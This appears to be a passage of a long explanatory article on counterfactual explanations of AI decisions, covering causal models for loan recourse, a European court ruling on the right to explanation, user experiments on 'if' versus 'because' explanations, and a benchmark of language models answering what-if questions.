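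Baron therefore proposes giving people two lists. One would be searchable and contain every input that caused the decision, alone or with others. The other would contain a few practical suggestions of the usual kind. The full list could require a lot of computation. With 20 inputs, there are 1,048,575 possible groups to test, most of them with many combinations of values. Baron leaves open whether this is feasible.

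His reply refutes the charge that counterfactual explanations report only correlations between a model's inputs and outputs. It does not remove the worry about models like the one that detects metal tokens, but the fault there is in what the model learned. A counterfactual that mentions the token reports a real cause of the prediction and could help a developer find the fault.

### When one input affects another

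The lender's formula treats income and savings as separate, but in life one affects the other. Suppose that for this applicant

savings = 0.3 × income − 7

where the −7 stands for everything else that affects their savings, such as their rent. With an income of 40, they save 12 − 7 = 5, as before.

If the savings stay at 5, the applicant needs an income of 50. But someone who earned 50 would save 0.3 × 50 − 7 = 8, and would score 33. When savings respond to income, the score is 0.5 × income + 0.3 × income − 7, or 0.8 × income − 7. This reaches the required 30 at an income of 46.25, when savings are 6.875. "With an income of 50 we would have accepted you" is true, but a smaller pay rise would have been enough.

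The explanation can also understate the income the applicant needs. Suppose the better-paid jobs are all in an expensive city, and every extra 10 in income reduces the applicant's savings by 1. At an income of 50 they would have savings of 4 and a score of 29, so the lender would refuse them again, and they would need an income of 52.5 to be approved.

Suppositions about savings are harder, because savings are an effect of income as well as a cause of the decision. The supposition "if your savings had been 10" can be read as an intervention on savings, such as a relative giving the applicant 5. The applicant's income would then still have been 40, and their score would have been 20 + 10 = 30. On a backtracking reading, the equation for savings still holds, so something that determines savings must have been different. If it was income and the −7 stayed the same, income would have been (10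 + 7) / 0.3, or about 56.7, and the score about 38.3.

Keeping the −7 is only one way to backtrack. The −7 could have been −2, or both income and the −7 could have changed. If incomes have a standard deviation of 20 and the other influences on savings have one of 4, the last row has the smallest combined change, calculated by measuring each change in standard deviations and adding the squares.

| What is different | Income | Other influences | Savings | Score |
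|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone sets the savings to 10 | 40 | no longer matter | 10 | 30 |
| The income | 56.7 | −7 | 10 | 38.3 |
| The other influences | 40 | −2 | 10 | 30 |
| Both | 51.5 | −5.5 | 10 | 35.8 |

The lender would accept the applicant in all four cases, but the decision can depend on why the savings differ. If an intervention had raised the savings to 9 and left income unchanged, the score would have been 29 and the lender would have refused the loan. If the savings had been 9 because income was higher, income would have been 53.3 and the score 35.7, and the lender would have granted the loan. An applicant wondering whether to ask a relative for 4 needs the intervention answer, since the other answer describes someone who saved more because they earned more.

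### Recourse through interventions

Recourse is an action that would turn a refusal into an acceptance. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera proposed in 2021 that programs should search for such actions directly, instead of for the nearest input that the model accepts. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee, 2025) describes the method. The program applies Pearl's three steps for counterfactuals, with the applicant's action as the intervention, and then runs the model on the result. It repeats this for different actions and reports the one that succeeds with the least effort. For the loan, it would compare raising the income by 6.25, raising the savings by 5, and raising both by smaller amounts. Someone still has to decide how to measure effort, so the problem of choosing a measure of distance remains.

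It also requires equations that describe how each input affects the others, which a lender is unlikely to have. Any subset of the inputs could be the one to act on, so the number of subsets to search doubles with each extra input.

Fatemi and colleagues add that people often criticise counterfactuals based on interventions for being unintuitive. That is not a strong objection here, because someone who moves to a better-paid job changes their income more or less from outside the equations and wants to know what will follow.

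### Stating what has to stay the same

An applicant told that an income of 46.25 would be enough might get the pay rise, spend the extra money, and apply again with savings of 5. Their score would then be 28.125, and the lender would refuse them.

Beckers proposes to prevent this by building the conditions into the explanation. His sufficient explanation consists of some values and a list of variables. If the values hold and nobody interferes with the listed variables, the outcome follows, whatever happens to everything else. His counterfactual explanation combines two sufficient explanations, one of the actual outcome and one of a different outcome, that differ only in the values of the supposed causes.

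For the loan, this gives different explanations with different conditions:

| Income that would have been enough | What has to stay at its actual value | What nobody may interfere with |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | savings of 5 | nothing |
| 46.25 | other influences on savings, at −7 | savings, which rise to 6.875 |

Beckers gives a similar lender example, adapted from Karimi and colleagues, in which the required income falls from 100,000 to 85,000 when savings respond to income. He stresses that holding something fixed is itself an intervention. To keep savings at 5 while earning 50, the applicant would have to spend 3 that they would otherwise have saved.

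The income of 60 from the previous section, which is enough whatever the savings, needs no conditions at all. Beckers calls this direct sufficiency.

Beckers proves that these distinctions disappear if no input affects any other. The required income would then be 50 whether or not anyone held the savings fixed. Many methods for suggesting actions assume that inputs don't affect each other, so they don't need a causal model. Beckers instead assumes that the explainer has a complete and exact one. His definitions show what a good explanation would have to contain, but he reports no experiments, and few lenders could fill in the table above for a real applicant.

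### Backtracking from the wanted decision

Backtracking methods look for the smallest change in the background conditions that would have led to the desired outcome, while keeping all the causal equations the same. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) made this practical for complicated data such as images. The method takes as input which variables cause which, and trains neural networks to learn the equations from data. It assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that the background conditions can be worked out from what is observed.

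For the loan, we can suppose that the score had been 30 and look for the nearest background conditions, measuring the changes as in the last row of the savings table. Income would have been 45.9 and the other influences −6.7, which gives savings of 7.1. The practical advice is then to earn 5.9 more and to save about 0.3 more than that income would normally lead you to save. We found this advice by reasoning backward from the decision, but the advice itself runs forward from causes to effects, and the lender's formula gives a score of 30 for the new income and savings.

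Kladny and colleagues tested the program on handwritten digits in which thicker strokes also made the image more intense. When they asked what a digit would have looked like with higher intensity, the program also made the strokes thicker. A method based on interventions raised the intensity but left the strokes thin, producing images unlike any in the data. When they gave their program the wrong causal direction, from intensity to thickness, its answers about thickness were wrong and varied with the distance measure used.

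They also used photographs of celebrities, with labels for age, gender, beard and baldness. To give an elderly woman a beard, the program changed her gender. It also made her balder, because age and gender affect baldness. A method with no causal model changed her gender but not her hair.

Thick strokes are the right answer for someone who wants to know what such digits look like, but someone who turns up the intensity on a screen will still see thin strokes. Backtracking is therefore better suited to describing realistic cases than to predicting what happens when someone changes one variable.

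Kladny and colleagues also point out that a model's prediction is always an effect of its inputs, but the thing it predicts may be the cause of those inputs. If we suppose that a program had not diagnosed an infection, we look for a lower temperature that would have changed its output. If we suppose instead that the patient had no infection, we work out what her temperature would then have been. Kladny and colleagues' method can handle the second supposition if the infection is a variable in the causal model.

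Fatemi and colleagues combine the two approaches in a method called BRACE. It minimises

change in the inputs + λ × change in the background conditions

among inputs that get the wanted decision. With λ at 0, this is Wachter and colleagues' search for the nearest input. As λ grows, it approaches Kladny and colleagues' method. They also prove that, when background conditions can be worked out from the observed values, every intervention has a matching change in the background conditions. In the loan example, a gift of 5 has the same result as changing the −7 to −2.

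They tested BRACE on two applicants from a German credit dataset, assuming that gender and age affect the size of the loan, which in turn affects the repayment period. One was a 24-year-old woman who wanted to borrow $4,308 over 48 months. The model classed her as high-risk. The table gives the changes each method suggested to make her low-risk, with the monthly payment before interest.

| Method | Age | Loan | Months | Monthly payment |
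|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (her application) | 24 | $4,308 | 48 | $90 |
| Nearest input | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 | $131 |
| Recourse through interventions | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 | $131 |
| BRACE, λ = 1 | 24 | $4,087 | 33.0 | $124 |
| BRACE, λ = 1.2 | 24 | $3,736 | 33.3 | $112 |
| Kladny and colleagues' method | 27.2 | $2,727 | 35.7 | $76 |

The nearest input and the intervention method agree because the repayment period comes last in the causal order, so changing it affects no other input. Fatemi and colleagues consider their answers more practical because the monthly payment rises less, but no applicants judged any of the suggestions. Measured by monthly payment, Kladny and colleagues' method does best, although it would have the applicant borrow over a third less and be three years older.

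The example also shows that a causal model of the inputs is still far from a causal model of repayment. A shorter repayment period makes the classifier rate the woman as low-risk, but it may not make her more likely to repay, because her monthly payments would rise by up to 46 per cent.

### Explaining a decision so that someone can contest it

A person contesting a decision needs information about the model much more than about the world. European law gives people a right to information about the model, and the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment describes what that right covers. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk. But the information the company gave her suggested that her credit was very good. A court in Vienna asked the Court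 of Justice what the company had to explain.

The Court ruled that she could demand a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. She had to be able to understand which of her personal data the company had used.

In the judgment, the Court of Justice also wrote that the Vienna court "could", among other things, find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This sentence is in the Court's reasoning, not its formal ruling, and it leaves the decision to the Vienna court. In its press release, the Court wrote that giving such information "could in particular be appropriate". So the Court accepts counterfactual explanations as one possible way to comply, but does not require them.

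The variation in question is in the data, and the different result is that of the assessment. A company can work out how one affects the other by running its model, without knowing how its customers' circumstances affect one another. The phrase "the extent to which" also seems to require more than the single nearest change. It fits better with a set of forward what-if answers that show which changes in the data would have mattered and how large they would have had to be.

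According to the Court, the main purpose of the right is to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it. An expert in the Vienna case listed date of birth, address and sex among the data that such a score can use. Baron's point about missing causes matters here because a program limited to things people can change would leave out date of birth and sex, although these might be the best grounds for a challenge. Telling the woman which data the company used would reveal that sex was among them, but not whether it made a difference.

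Sometimes no variation in the data would reveal an unfair reason. In an example from Beckers, Billy and Cindy can each reject a job applicant. Billy rejects everyone who is religious, and Cindy rejects everyone who is not. A religious applicant would still have been rejected if they had not been religious, so no true counterfactual explanation mentions religion, even though Billy rejected them for being religious.

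Beckers's definition of an actual cause counts the applicant's religion as a cause of the outcome, because being religious is enough for a rejection as long as nobody interferes with Billy's decision, and not being religious would not have led to a rejection through Billy. To find this out, the applicant would need to know how Billy and Cindy decide, and an account of the procedure actually applied would provide that kind of information.

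## Experiments with people who receive explanations of AI decisions

The Court of Justice wants people affected by an automated decision to be able to understand the explanation. Only experiments can show whether they do, and designers of explanation programs have seldom run them. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations for AI. Only 21 per cent of them included any test with users, and about 7 per cent tested a specific property of the method they proposed.

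Experimenters usually measure understanding by asking people to predict what a program will decide in new cases. They also ask how satisfying people find the explanations and how much they trust the program. These measures can diverge, as when an explanation raises people's trust without improving their predictions.

### "Because" and "if" for the same decision

Warren and colleagues invented SafeLimit, an app that classes people as over or under the legal alcohol limit for driving. It applies a standard formula to the number of units a person drank, how long they drank, their weight, their gender and whether their stomach was full. The researchers recruited 127 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant guessed the app's classification of 40 people and saw the right answer after each guess. They then guessed its classification of 40 others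 without feedback.

In the first half, three groups received different feedback. One group read counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another read causal explanations, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A control group saw only the verdict.

| Group | People | Correct guesses, both halves | Satisfaction | Trust |
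|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 43 | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Verdict only | 43 | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent correct answers, so nobody learned the formula well. The counterfactual group gave about four more correct answers out of 80 than the control group. Warren and colleagues put this difference at 0.22 standard deviations, although the means and spreads they report imply nearly 0.6. The difference between the counterfactual and causal groups was under two answers in 80, which could easily be due to chance.

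The ratings differed much more. The counterfactual group was 0.76 standard deviations more satisfied than the causal group and 0.88 standard deviations more trusting. People who read causal explanations gave lower ratings than people who read no explanation, but that difference was not reliable.

Warren and colleagues suggest that people disliked the causal explanations because they added nothing. Participants could already see in a table that John drank 4 units. From the counterfactual they learned something that wasn't in the causal explanation, that the limit for someone like John lies between 3 and 4 units. The two kinds of explanation therefore differed in how much information they gave as well as in wording.

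Whichever explanation they had read, people improved from the first half of the experiment to the second on the questions about gender and stomach fullness, but not on those about units, weight or duration. Programs that search for counterfactuals generally convert every feature to numbers and treat them alike, but people seem to learn more from a feature with two values than from one with 60.

*User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI*, a 2024 doctoral thesis, adds experiments with 136 and 211 people and reports the same pattern, in which counterfactual explanations improve slightly on causal ones and users prefer them.

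### Predicting the app and deciding for oneself

In four experiments published in 2023, which Byrne draws on in her review, Celar and Byrne took the numbers out of the explanations. Their counterfactual explanations mentioned "more" or "fewer" units and their causal explanations "many" or "few", so the two kinds gave nearly the same information. Participants read 16 cases with the app's verdict and an explanation, and rated how helpful each explanation was. They then judged 16 new cases without a verdict or an explanation.

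Half the participants used SafeLimit. The others used ChemSafe, an invented app that classed chemicals as safe or unsafe to handle. It had the same cases and logic, but the researchers had replaced the familiar features with technical ones that few people would have prior beliefs about, such as an occupational exposure limit.

In some experiments, people predicted the app's verdict. In others, they imagined that the details were their own and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. An answer counted as accurate if it matched the app's verdict. In the last two experiments, the researchers made the app wrong by reversing every verdict and explanation, so that drinking fewer units, for instance, supposedly put a person over the limit.

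The numbers in brackets are partial eta squared, the share of the variation between people that the type of explanation accounts for, excluding variation due to the other factors in the design.

| People | App | Task | Rated more helpful | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 177 | right | predict the app | counterfactual (0.11) | no reliable difference |
| 173 | right | decide for oneself | no reliable difference (0.02) | counterfactual (0.03) |
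| 184 | always wrong | predict the app | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |
| 186 | always wrong | decide for oneself | no reliable difference (0.02) | no reliable difference |

When people predicted the decisions of a correct app, they found counterfactual explanations clearly more helpful but were no more accurate with them. Their preference was weaker when they made their own decisions, but counterfactuals then improved their accuracy slightly. Celar and Byrne find this somewhat reassuring because people's preference for counterfactuals matched their performance in their own decisions. They link this result to the idea that counterfactual thoughts help people plan what to do next.

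The advantage held only for cases that the app would have called safe, where people who had read counterfactual explanations were more accurate than those who had read causal ones. They were less accurate on cases that it would have called unsafe. Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation has a stronger effect when it mentions the bad outcome. A counterfactual explanation mentions it when the person was under the limit ("would have been over"), and a causal explanation mentions it when the person was over the limit.

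A simpler reading is that people who had read counterfactual explanations became more willing to go ahead, whether or not it was safe. The cases in this second phase came without explanations, and the matching answer was to go ahead in every safe case and hold back in every unsafe one. A group that goes ahead more often therefore scores higher on the safe cases and lower on the unsafe ones. Judging by the centres of the confidence intervals that Celar and Byrne give, the counterfactual group went ahead about 15 percentage points more often in the safe cases and 8 points more often in the unsafe ones. The app was about drinking and driving, so the extra mistakes in the unsafe cases are the kind that hurt people. The net gain in accuracy is half the difference between the two figures, or about 3.5 points.

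The experiments with reversed verdicts show that people learned little about the apps from either kind of explanation. The table gives the percentage of people's predictions that matched the app's verdict.

| | App right | App always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 66% | 42% |
| Chemicals | 56% | 52% |

If prior knowledge helps people match a correct app as much as it hinders them in matching a reversed one, then for alcohol it accounts for 12 points and learning from the 16 explained cases adds 4, because 50 + 12 + 4 = 66 and 50 − 12 + 4 = 42. For chemicals, the same calculation gives 2 points for prior knowledge and 4 for learning. This is only a rough estimate because different people took part in the two experiments, but it suggests that most of the accuracy above 50% in the alcohol task came from people's existing beliefs about alcohol.

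People noticed that something was wrong when they knew the subject. They rated the reversed explanations as less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, and the difference was large (0.34 when they predicted the app's decisions and 0.40 when they made their own). An explanation that makes a false causal claim, whether it begins with "because" or "if", can therefore expose a bad program, but only to someone who can recognise the claim as false.

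An explanation can also improve people's accuracy without being the one they prefer. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes a user study by Wang and Yin in which counterfactual explanations improved people's predictions of an AI's decisions without reliably making them more confident. Designers cannot infer how well people understand a program from satisfaction ratings alone, or infer satisfaction from understanding alone.

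### Forward, diagnostic and inverse tasks

In the experiments with SafeLimit, people always reasoned from a person's details to the verdict. Dai and colleagues varied the direction of reasoning in *Counterfactual Explanations for Prediction and Diagnosis in XAI* (2022), using a simulated grass-growth app for dairy farmers. Some questions were about the outcome the app would predict from information about its causes, and others were about the cause it would diagnose from information about the outcome. A second experiment moved the task to an alien planet. The two experiments had 243 participants in total.

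The researchers also varied the explanations. Some were counterfactual and others were prefactual, about what could still happen.

People were more accurate at diagnosing causes than at predicting outcomes. Causal and counterfactual explanations helped them equally in both tasks. Dai (2025) adds in the doctoral thesis *How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations* that people were equally satisfied with both kinds of explanation.

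It is unsurprising that the tense made no difference in this setting. There was no reason for the farming app's rule to change between the explanation and the test, so its prefactuals could not turn out false, whereas a lender's can if the lender changes its rule.

The advantage for diagnosis fits the evidence that people overlook alternative causes more when they predict than when they diagnose. However, "Will the grass grow well?" and "Was there enough rain?" are different questions about the same app, and one may be easier for reasons unrelated to the direction of reasoning, such as how often each answer is "yes".

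Diagnosis also differs from the inverse question that a refused applicant asks. A farmer diagnosing a cause works out what led to an outcome that has already happened, while the applicant looks for a change that would bring about an outcome they want. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave people the applicant's task and compared it with forward prediction.

They trained neural networks to classify wines by quality and mushrooms by whether they were edible, from six attributes each. They hid what the labels meant, so that people could not rely on knowing about wine or mushrooms. The participants, 340 people from Prolific, received a simplified description of how the AI decides:

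- The "weights" group saw a number for each attribute, to multiply by the attribute's value and add up.
- The "rules" group saw a decision tree, a branching series of questions such as whether the alcohol level is above 11.
- A third group saw sometimes one and sometimes the other.

Each person first did 40 forward tasks, guessing the AI's label for a wine or a mushroom. They then did 40 inverse tasks, in which they had to reverse the AI's label by changing one attribute as little as possible. The description was on the screen in some trials, and in others people had to remember it.

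The lender's formula shows why the inverse task requires more work. To predict the decision for an income of 40 and savings of 5, an applicant halves 40, adds 5 and compares the result with 30. To find what would reverse the decision, the applicant must also notice that the score is 5 short, choose whether to change income or savings, and divide 5 by the weight of the one chosen. The applicant would need 10 more income or 5 more savings.

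In an earlier study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud during such tasks. Some did the division, at least when the weights were on the screen. Others picked the attribute with the most influence and changed it until they felt that the label would flip. With a decision tree, they moved an attribute across one of its thresholds. Some repeated their previous change, which takes no thought and often fails because the next case is different.

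The figures below are for the comparisons in which the two descriptions differed reliably.

| Task | Weights | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the label of a mushroom, description on screen | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| Guess the label of a wine, description from memory | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| Change one attribute to reverse the label of a wine | 43.6% | 26.8% |

People did worse on the inverse tasks. Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute this to the inverse reasoning, and their computer model of how people choose among strategies supports this explanation. According to the model, people with a decision tree repeated an earlier change in about 43 per cent of trials.

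Part of the gap has other causes. Someone who guesses between two labels is right half the time, while a random change to a random attribute may reverse the label much less often, so 44 per cent on the inverse task is not obviously worse than 66 per cent on the forward one. The inverse tasks always came second, and people got no feedback on them. The descriptions also only approximated the neural network, matching its label in 90 per cent of the cases. A person who changes an attribute by the smallest amount the description allows ends up at the boundary, where a small mismatch between the description and the network can make the answer wrong. In the researchers' simulations, people who went further past the boundary succeeded more often.

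Still, Warren and colleagues describe two earlier studies that support the same conclusion. People in these studies found it harder to say what change would affect a system's recommendation, or whether a given change would affect it, than to predict the recommendation from the inputs.

This is a reason to have the program do the inverse search and give people the result as a forward conditional, such as "with an income of 50 we would have accepted you", which they can understand without dividing anything. People who receive only the formula, or a list of the most important factors, have to do the harder inverse search themselves.

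The program still has to choose which counterfactual to show, and people often do not want the nearest one. In a pilot study for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 20 people recruited online chose among counterfactual explanations and picked the closest one in only 64 per cent of cases. The researchers then studied 41 people over two days in realistic credit scenarios and built a model of how people weigh the options, which predicted their preferred explanation 84 per cent of the time. This supports the idea that the burden of a change differs from person to person, which a search cannot take into account if it measures distance in the same way for everyone.

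### Mistaking the model for the world

A counterfactual explanation can be true of a model and give a reader a false idea of what causes what. Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether this happens in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*. They told participants that a friend, Tom, wanted a higher salary, and that an AI system predicted from various factors that he earned less than £30,000 a year.

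The researchers made up nine factors. Some plausibly raise pay, such as an advanced degree. Some look irrelevant, such as owning an office plant. Others are more likely to be effects of a high salary, such as renting a penthouse.

The first experiment had 93 participants in three groups. The first group considered the factors without hearing about any AI. The second heard about the AI and its prediction for Tom. The third also read a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the AI would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

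Everyone then answered two main questions about each factor, on a scale from 0 to 100:

- Would you expect employees with an office plant to have higher salaries? This measures whether people think the factor predicts salary.
- Would you recommend that Tom buy an office plant in the hope of increasing his salary? This measures whether they think the factor causes it.

People who read the counterfactual explanations gave higher answers to the question about what Tom should do than either of the other groups. Hearing the prediction alone had no reliable effect on that question. Hearing about the AI did raise people's answers to the question about what to expect, but adding explanations did not reliably raise them further.

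The explanations changed the advice people gave without reliably changing the association they expected between plants and salaries, so the advice probably did not follow from a new belief that the two go together. People seem to have mistaken a statement about the AI's prediction for one about Tom's pay.

The effect was small, and the group people were in accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in their answers. It was absent for the degree and for working in a particular sector, where people already thought that a change would help, so their answers had little room to rise. It appeared for the other factors, where a false belief would do more harm than the belief that a degree raises pay.

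A second experiment with 271 people repeated the first and added a warning for half of them. Those who also received explanations were warned that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with salary need not cause it, and that the explanations describe the correlations the AI found. Counterfactual explanations again made people more willing to recommend changes when there was no warning, but people who received both the explanations and the warning were no more willing than those who had seen only the prediction.

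The warning worked under favourable conditions. People saw it on its own page and again before they answered the questions about each factor, and it nearly told them the right answer. A sentence at the bottom of a lender's letter would have less effect. The warning also lowered people's answers for almost all the factors, so it may have weakened some correct beliefs.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* gives some independent support to the idea that a short message can help. In its first experiment, researchers told one group how often an AI made mistakes, another how often it was right, and a control group neither. They found that warning people about errors reduces the bias they pick up from a biased AI. That bias was not a causal belief, however, so the parallel is loose.

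Tešić and Hahn did not include a group that read causal explanations, such as "the AI predicted a low salary because Tom has no office plant", so their results do not show that "if" is more misleading than "because". A causal explanation might produce the same mistake or a worse one. Tešić and Hahn also wrote the explanations themselves, and a real model would rarely change its prediction of someone's salary because of a plant. But models do learn from such correlates, as with the metal token in the X-rays, and an applicant has less reason to be suspicious when the feature looks sensible.

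For designing explanations, the wording of the consequent matters more here than the wording of the antecedent. "If you had rented a safety deposit box, the bank's program would have accepted you" at least names the program. But naming the program is not enough by itself, since Tešić and Hahn's explanations named the AI every time and people still drew conclusions about the world.

### Understanding or persuasion

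A counterfactual explanation can also change what people choose. Byrne describes experiments that use a well-known problem in which a disease threatens to kill 600 people. Program A will save 200 of them. Program B has a one in three chance of saving all 600 and a two in three chance of saving nobody. Most people choose A. If the same options are described by the number who will die, most people choose B instead.

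After participants chose a program, they heard that an AI system recommended the other one. About a fifth to a quarter of those who had made the typical choice switched, compared with about half when the recommendation came from a human expert.

People followed the AI's recommendation more often when it came with the counterfactual explanation that choosing program A would have led to a worse outcome in earlier cases. Between a third and nearly half of people then switched to the recommendation. A counterfactual about how things could have gone better also persuaded people. The matching causal explanation, that program B had led to the good outcomes in those cases, did not appear to persuade them.

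Byrne proposes that the counterfactual makes people think of possibilities they had left out. Someone who chooses to save 200 people may not have considered that 400 will die. If so, they switch because the explanation has improved their understanding of their own choice.

The experiment cannot establish this, because neither choice is a mistake. Program A saves 200 people, and program B, with a one in three chance of saving 600, also saves 200 on average. The switching rate therefore shows how much the explanation influenced people, but not whether it left them better informed.

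The two explanations also differ in what they assert. The counterfactual "The outcome would have been worse with A" compares the two programs, but the causal explanation "The outcome was good because of B" does not, since B may have caused a good outcome in cases where A would have done just as well. Suzy's rock, for example, broke a window that would have broken anyway. A careful listener who trusts the AI should therefore move further towards B after the counterfactual than after the causal explanation. On this view, people responded to evidence, and the word "if" had no special effect on them.

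Participants had no way to check that evidence, however, and nobody told them how the AI could know what would have happened in the previous cases. A lender can check a counterfactual about its own model, but nobody can check one about how many people would have died under another program. Because both claims have the same grammatical form, a listener may trust the second as much as the first, though it deserves less trust.

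Experiments could test whether counterfactual explanations help people understand a decision or just persuade them. In one, the AI could recommend a clearly worse option with an equally confident counterfactual. If as many people switched as when the recommendation was good, the explanation would be persuading them. In another, the AI could agree with people's first choice and mention the alternative. If counterfactuals make people think about the other side of the problem, some should begin to doubt their choice even though the AI supports it.

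Celar and Byrne's experiment with reversed apps comes close to the first of these tests. People who read counterfactual explanations did not follow a wrong app more than people who read causal ones, even for chemicals, where they could not spot the errors. If counterfactual explanations persuaded people regardless of their truth, those people should have followed the wrong app more. But people in that experiment judged new cases without an AI recommendation to accept or reject, so they had less opportunity to be swayed.

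Warren and colleagues describe a study in which people used a simulated app that gave advice about insulin doses. People who saw contrastive, rule-based explanations reported understanding the app better than people who saw none, but they were no better at predicting what it would do. They also tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

People may also favour an explanation because of what it would let them do. In other experiments in the thesis, Dai asked people to choose between competing causal explanations, and they preferred to attribute symptoms to a treatable disease rather than to one with no known treatment. Whether a disease is treatable is no evidence that a patient has it. A counterfactual explanation of a loan decision usually names something the applicant could change, so people may report satisfaction with such explanations partly because they are relieved that they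 can do something.

How well people perform after the AI is removed is a better sign of understanding. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), Gajos and others argue that most AI explanations are "unilateral", meaning that they justify the AI's choice without considering what the user was thinking. The researchers' program instead predicts which option a person is likely to choose and explains how the AI's choice differs from it. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved participants' own decision-making skills.

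That is closer to understanding than a change of mind is, and it comes from a contrast with the choice the listener would probably have made. Standard search methods ignore that choice. A program that searches for the nearest accepted input starts from the applicant's data and has no information about what the applicant already believes about the decision.

### What people do after the session

Tešić and Hahn's experiments took people about eight minutes, Celar and Byrne's first experiment about 15, Warren and colleagues' 28, and the study of wine and mushrooms 51. Learning about an app from 16 or 40 cases in one sitting differs from using a system daily for a year, as a doctor might, and from receiving one explanation of one decision, as an applicant might. The measured differences between "if" and "because" explanations might grow or disappear with practice.

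Most participants came from Prolific, and the researchers often recruited only native speakers of English. In Celar and Byrne's first experiment, 139 of the 177 participants were women and the average age was 25. The exclusions may matter more than the makeup of the samples. Bin Rawshan and colleagues kept 340 people and turned away 300 who failed questions about how to read the explanations. In their experiment on deciding for oneself, Celar and Byrne excluded 49 people for having strong views about drinking and driving or handling chemicals. Both exclusions make sense in an experiment on reasoning, but a bank has to write to all its customers, including those who would have failed the test, and an app about alcohol reaches people with strong views.

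The apps were simulations that used a fixed rule and gave one explanation per case. SafeLimit calculated its decisions with a formula, so every counterfactual about it was true unless the researchers deliberately made it false. The experiments did not include a lender that changes its criteria, or an explanation that is correct for the model but useless to an applicant whose savings will fall when they move to a better-paid job.

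Many studies also ask only for opinions. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), people on Prolific each rated 12 counterfactual explanations, presented as tables with the changed features highlighted, for qualities such as plausibility and how satisfying they were. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), people imagined six scenes in a smart home or office and chose between a causal explanation, a counterfactual one and none. In one scene, nobody could change any of the relevant conditions, and the two explanations differed only in wording. A designer can learn from such ratings and choices which explanation people would like to receive, but not whether it would help them understand the system better.

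The largest gap concerns recourse, the purpose for which designers most often recommend counterfactual explanations. The two-day credit study comes nearest to testing it, but its participants chose among explanations in a scenario and had not been refused by a real lender. To find out whether an explanation such as "with an income of 50 we would have accepted you" helps, researchers would have to give different explanations to real applicants and check months later who had tried to raise their income, who had saved instead, who had applied again and whom the lender had then accepted.

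## Tests of language models that answer what-if questions and explain their own answers

A lender could also give its applications to a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write replies. After refusing an applicant, the model might write "I refused because the income was too low" or "With an income of 50 I would have accepted". Either sentence could be fluent and false. The search programs described earlier run the classifier on a changed input before they report it, but a language model can write the second sentence without processing an application with an income of 50. To check the claim, the lender has to submit that application.

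Language models write just as fluently about the rest of the world. If someone asks how recent history would have gone without smartphones, the model produces a counterfactual that nobody can check by running a test.

### What-if questions about the world

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents WhatIfBench, a set of 220 questions taken mostly from online forums and question sites. Each question states a supposed change, such as "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?", and the model has to explain the consequences over several causal steps. Science and technology are the subject of 113 questions, history and society of 79, and the other 28 combine the two.

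Nobody knows the right answers, so the researchers score the explanation instead of the conclusion. They use another language model, GPT-5.4, as the judge:

1. The judge splits the answer into separate claims and lists the causal links between them.
2. For each link, it decides whether the text of the answer clearly supports it. The process score is the percentage of links that pass.
3. It rates the answer from 1 to 10 on criteria written for that question, such as whether the answer keeps to the supposed change and covers the main mechanisms. The rubric score is the average rating, as a percentage.
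4. The final score is the average of the process and rubric scores.

| Model | Process | Rubric | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.8 | 54.5 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.1 | 46.5 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 52.0 |

Every model scored higher on science and technology than on history and society. Among weak answers, which scored below 60, the most common fault for every model was a causal gap, where the answer gives a consequence without the steps that would lead to it. This fault appeared in 49 per cent of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 70 per cent of DeepSeek's. GPT-5.5 drifted away from the supposed change in 15 per cent of its weak answers, and the other models did so in 30 to 39 per cent of theirs.

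The process score measures whether an answer supports its own causal links, not whether those links hold in the world, so a well-argued falsehood can pass. GPT-5.5's score of 64.6 therefore does not mean that it was right 65 per cent of the time. Some low scores may also reflect errors by the judge, since human checkers found that only 89 to 92 per cent of the links it extracted were valid. However, its final scores agreed fairly well with people's (a correlation of 0.83, against 0.94 between people), and a different judge, Claude Sonnet 5, ranked the six models in the same order.

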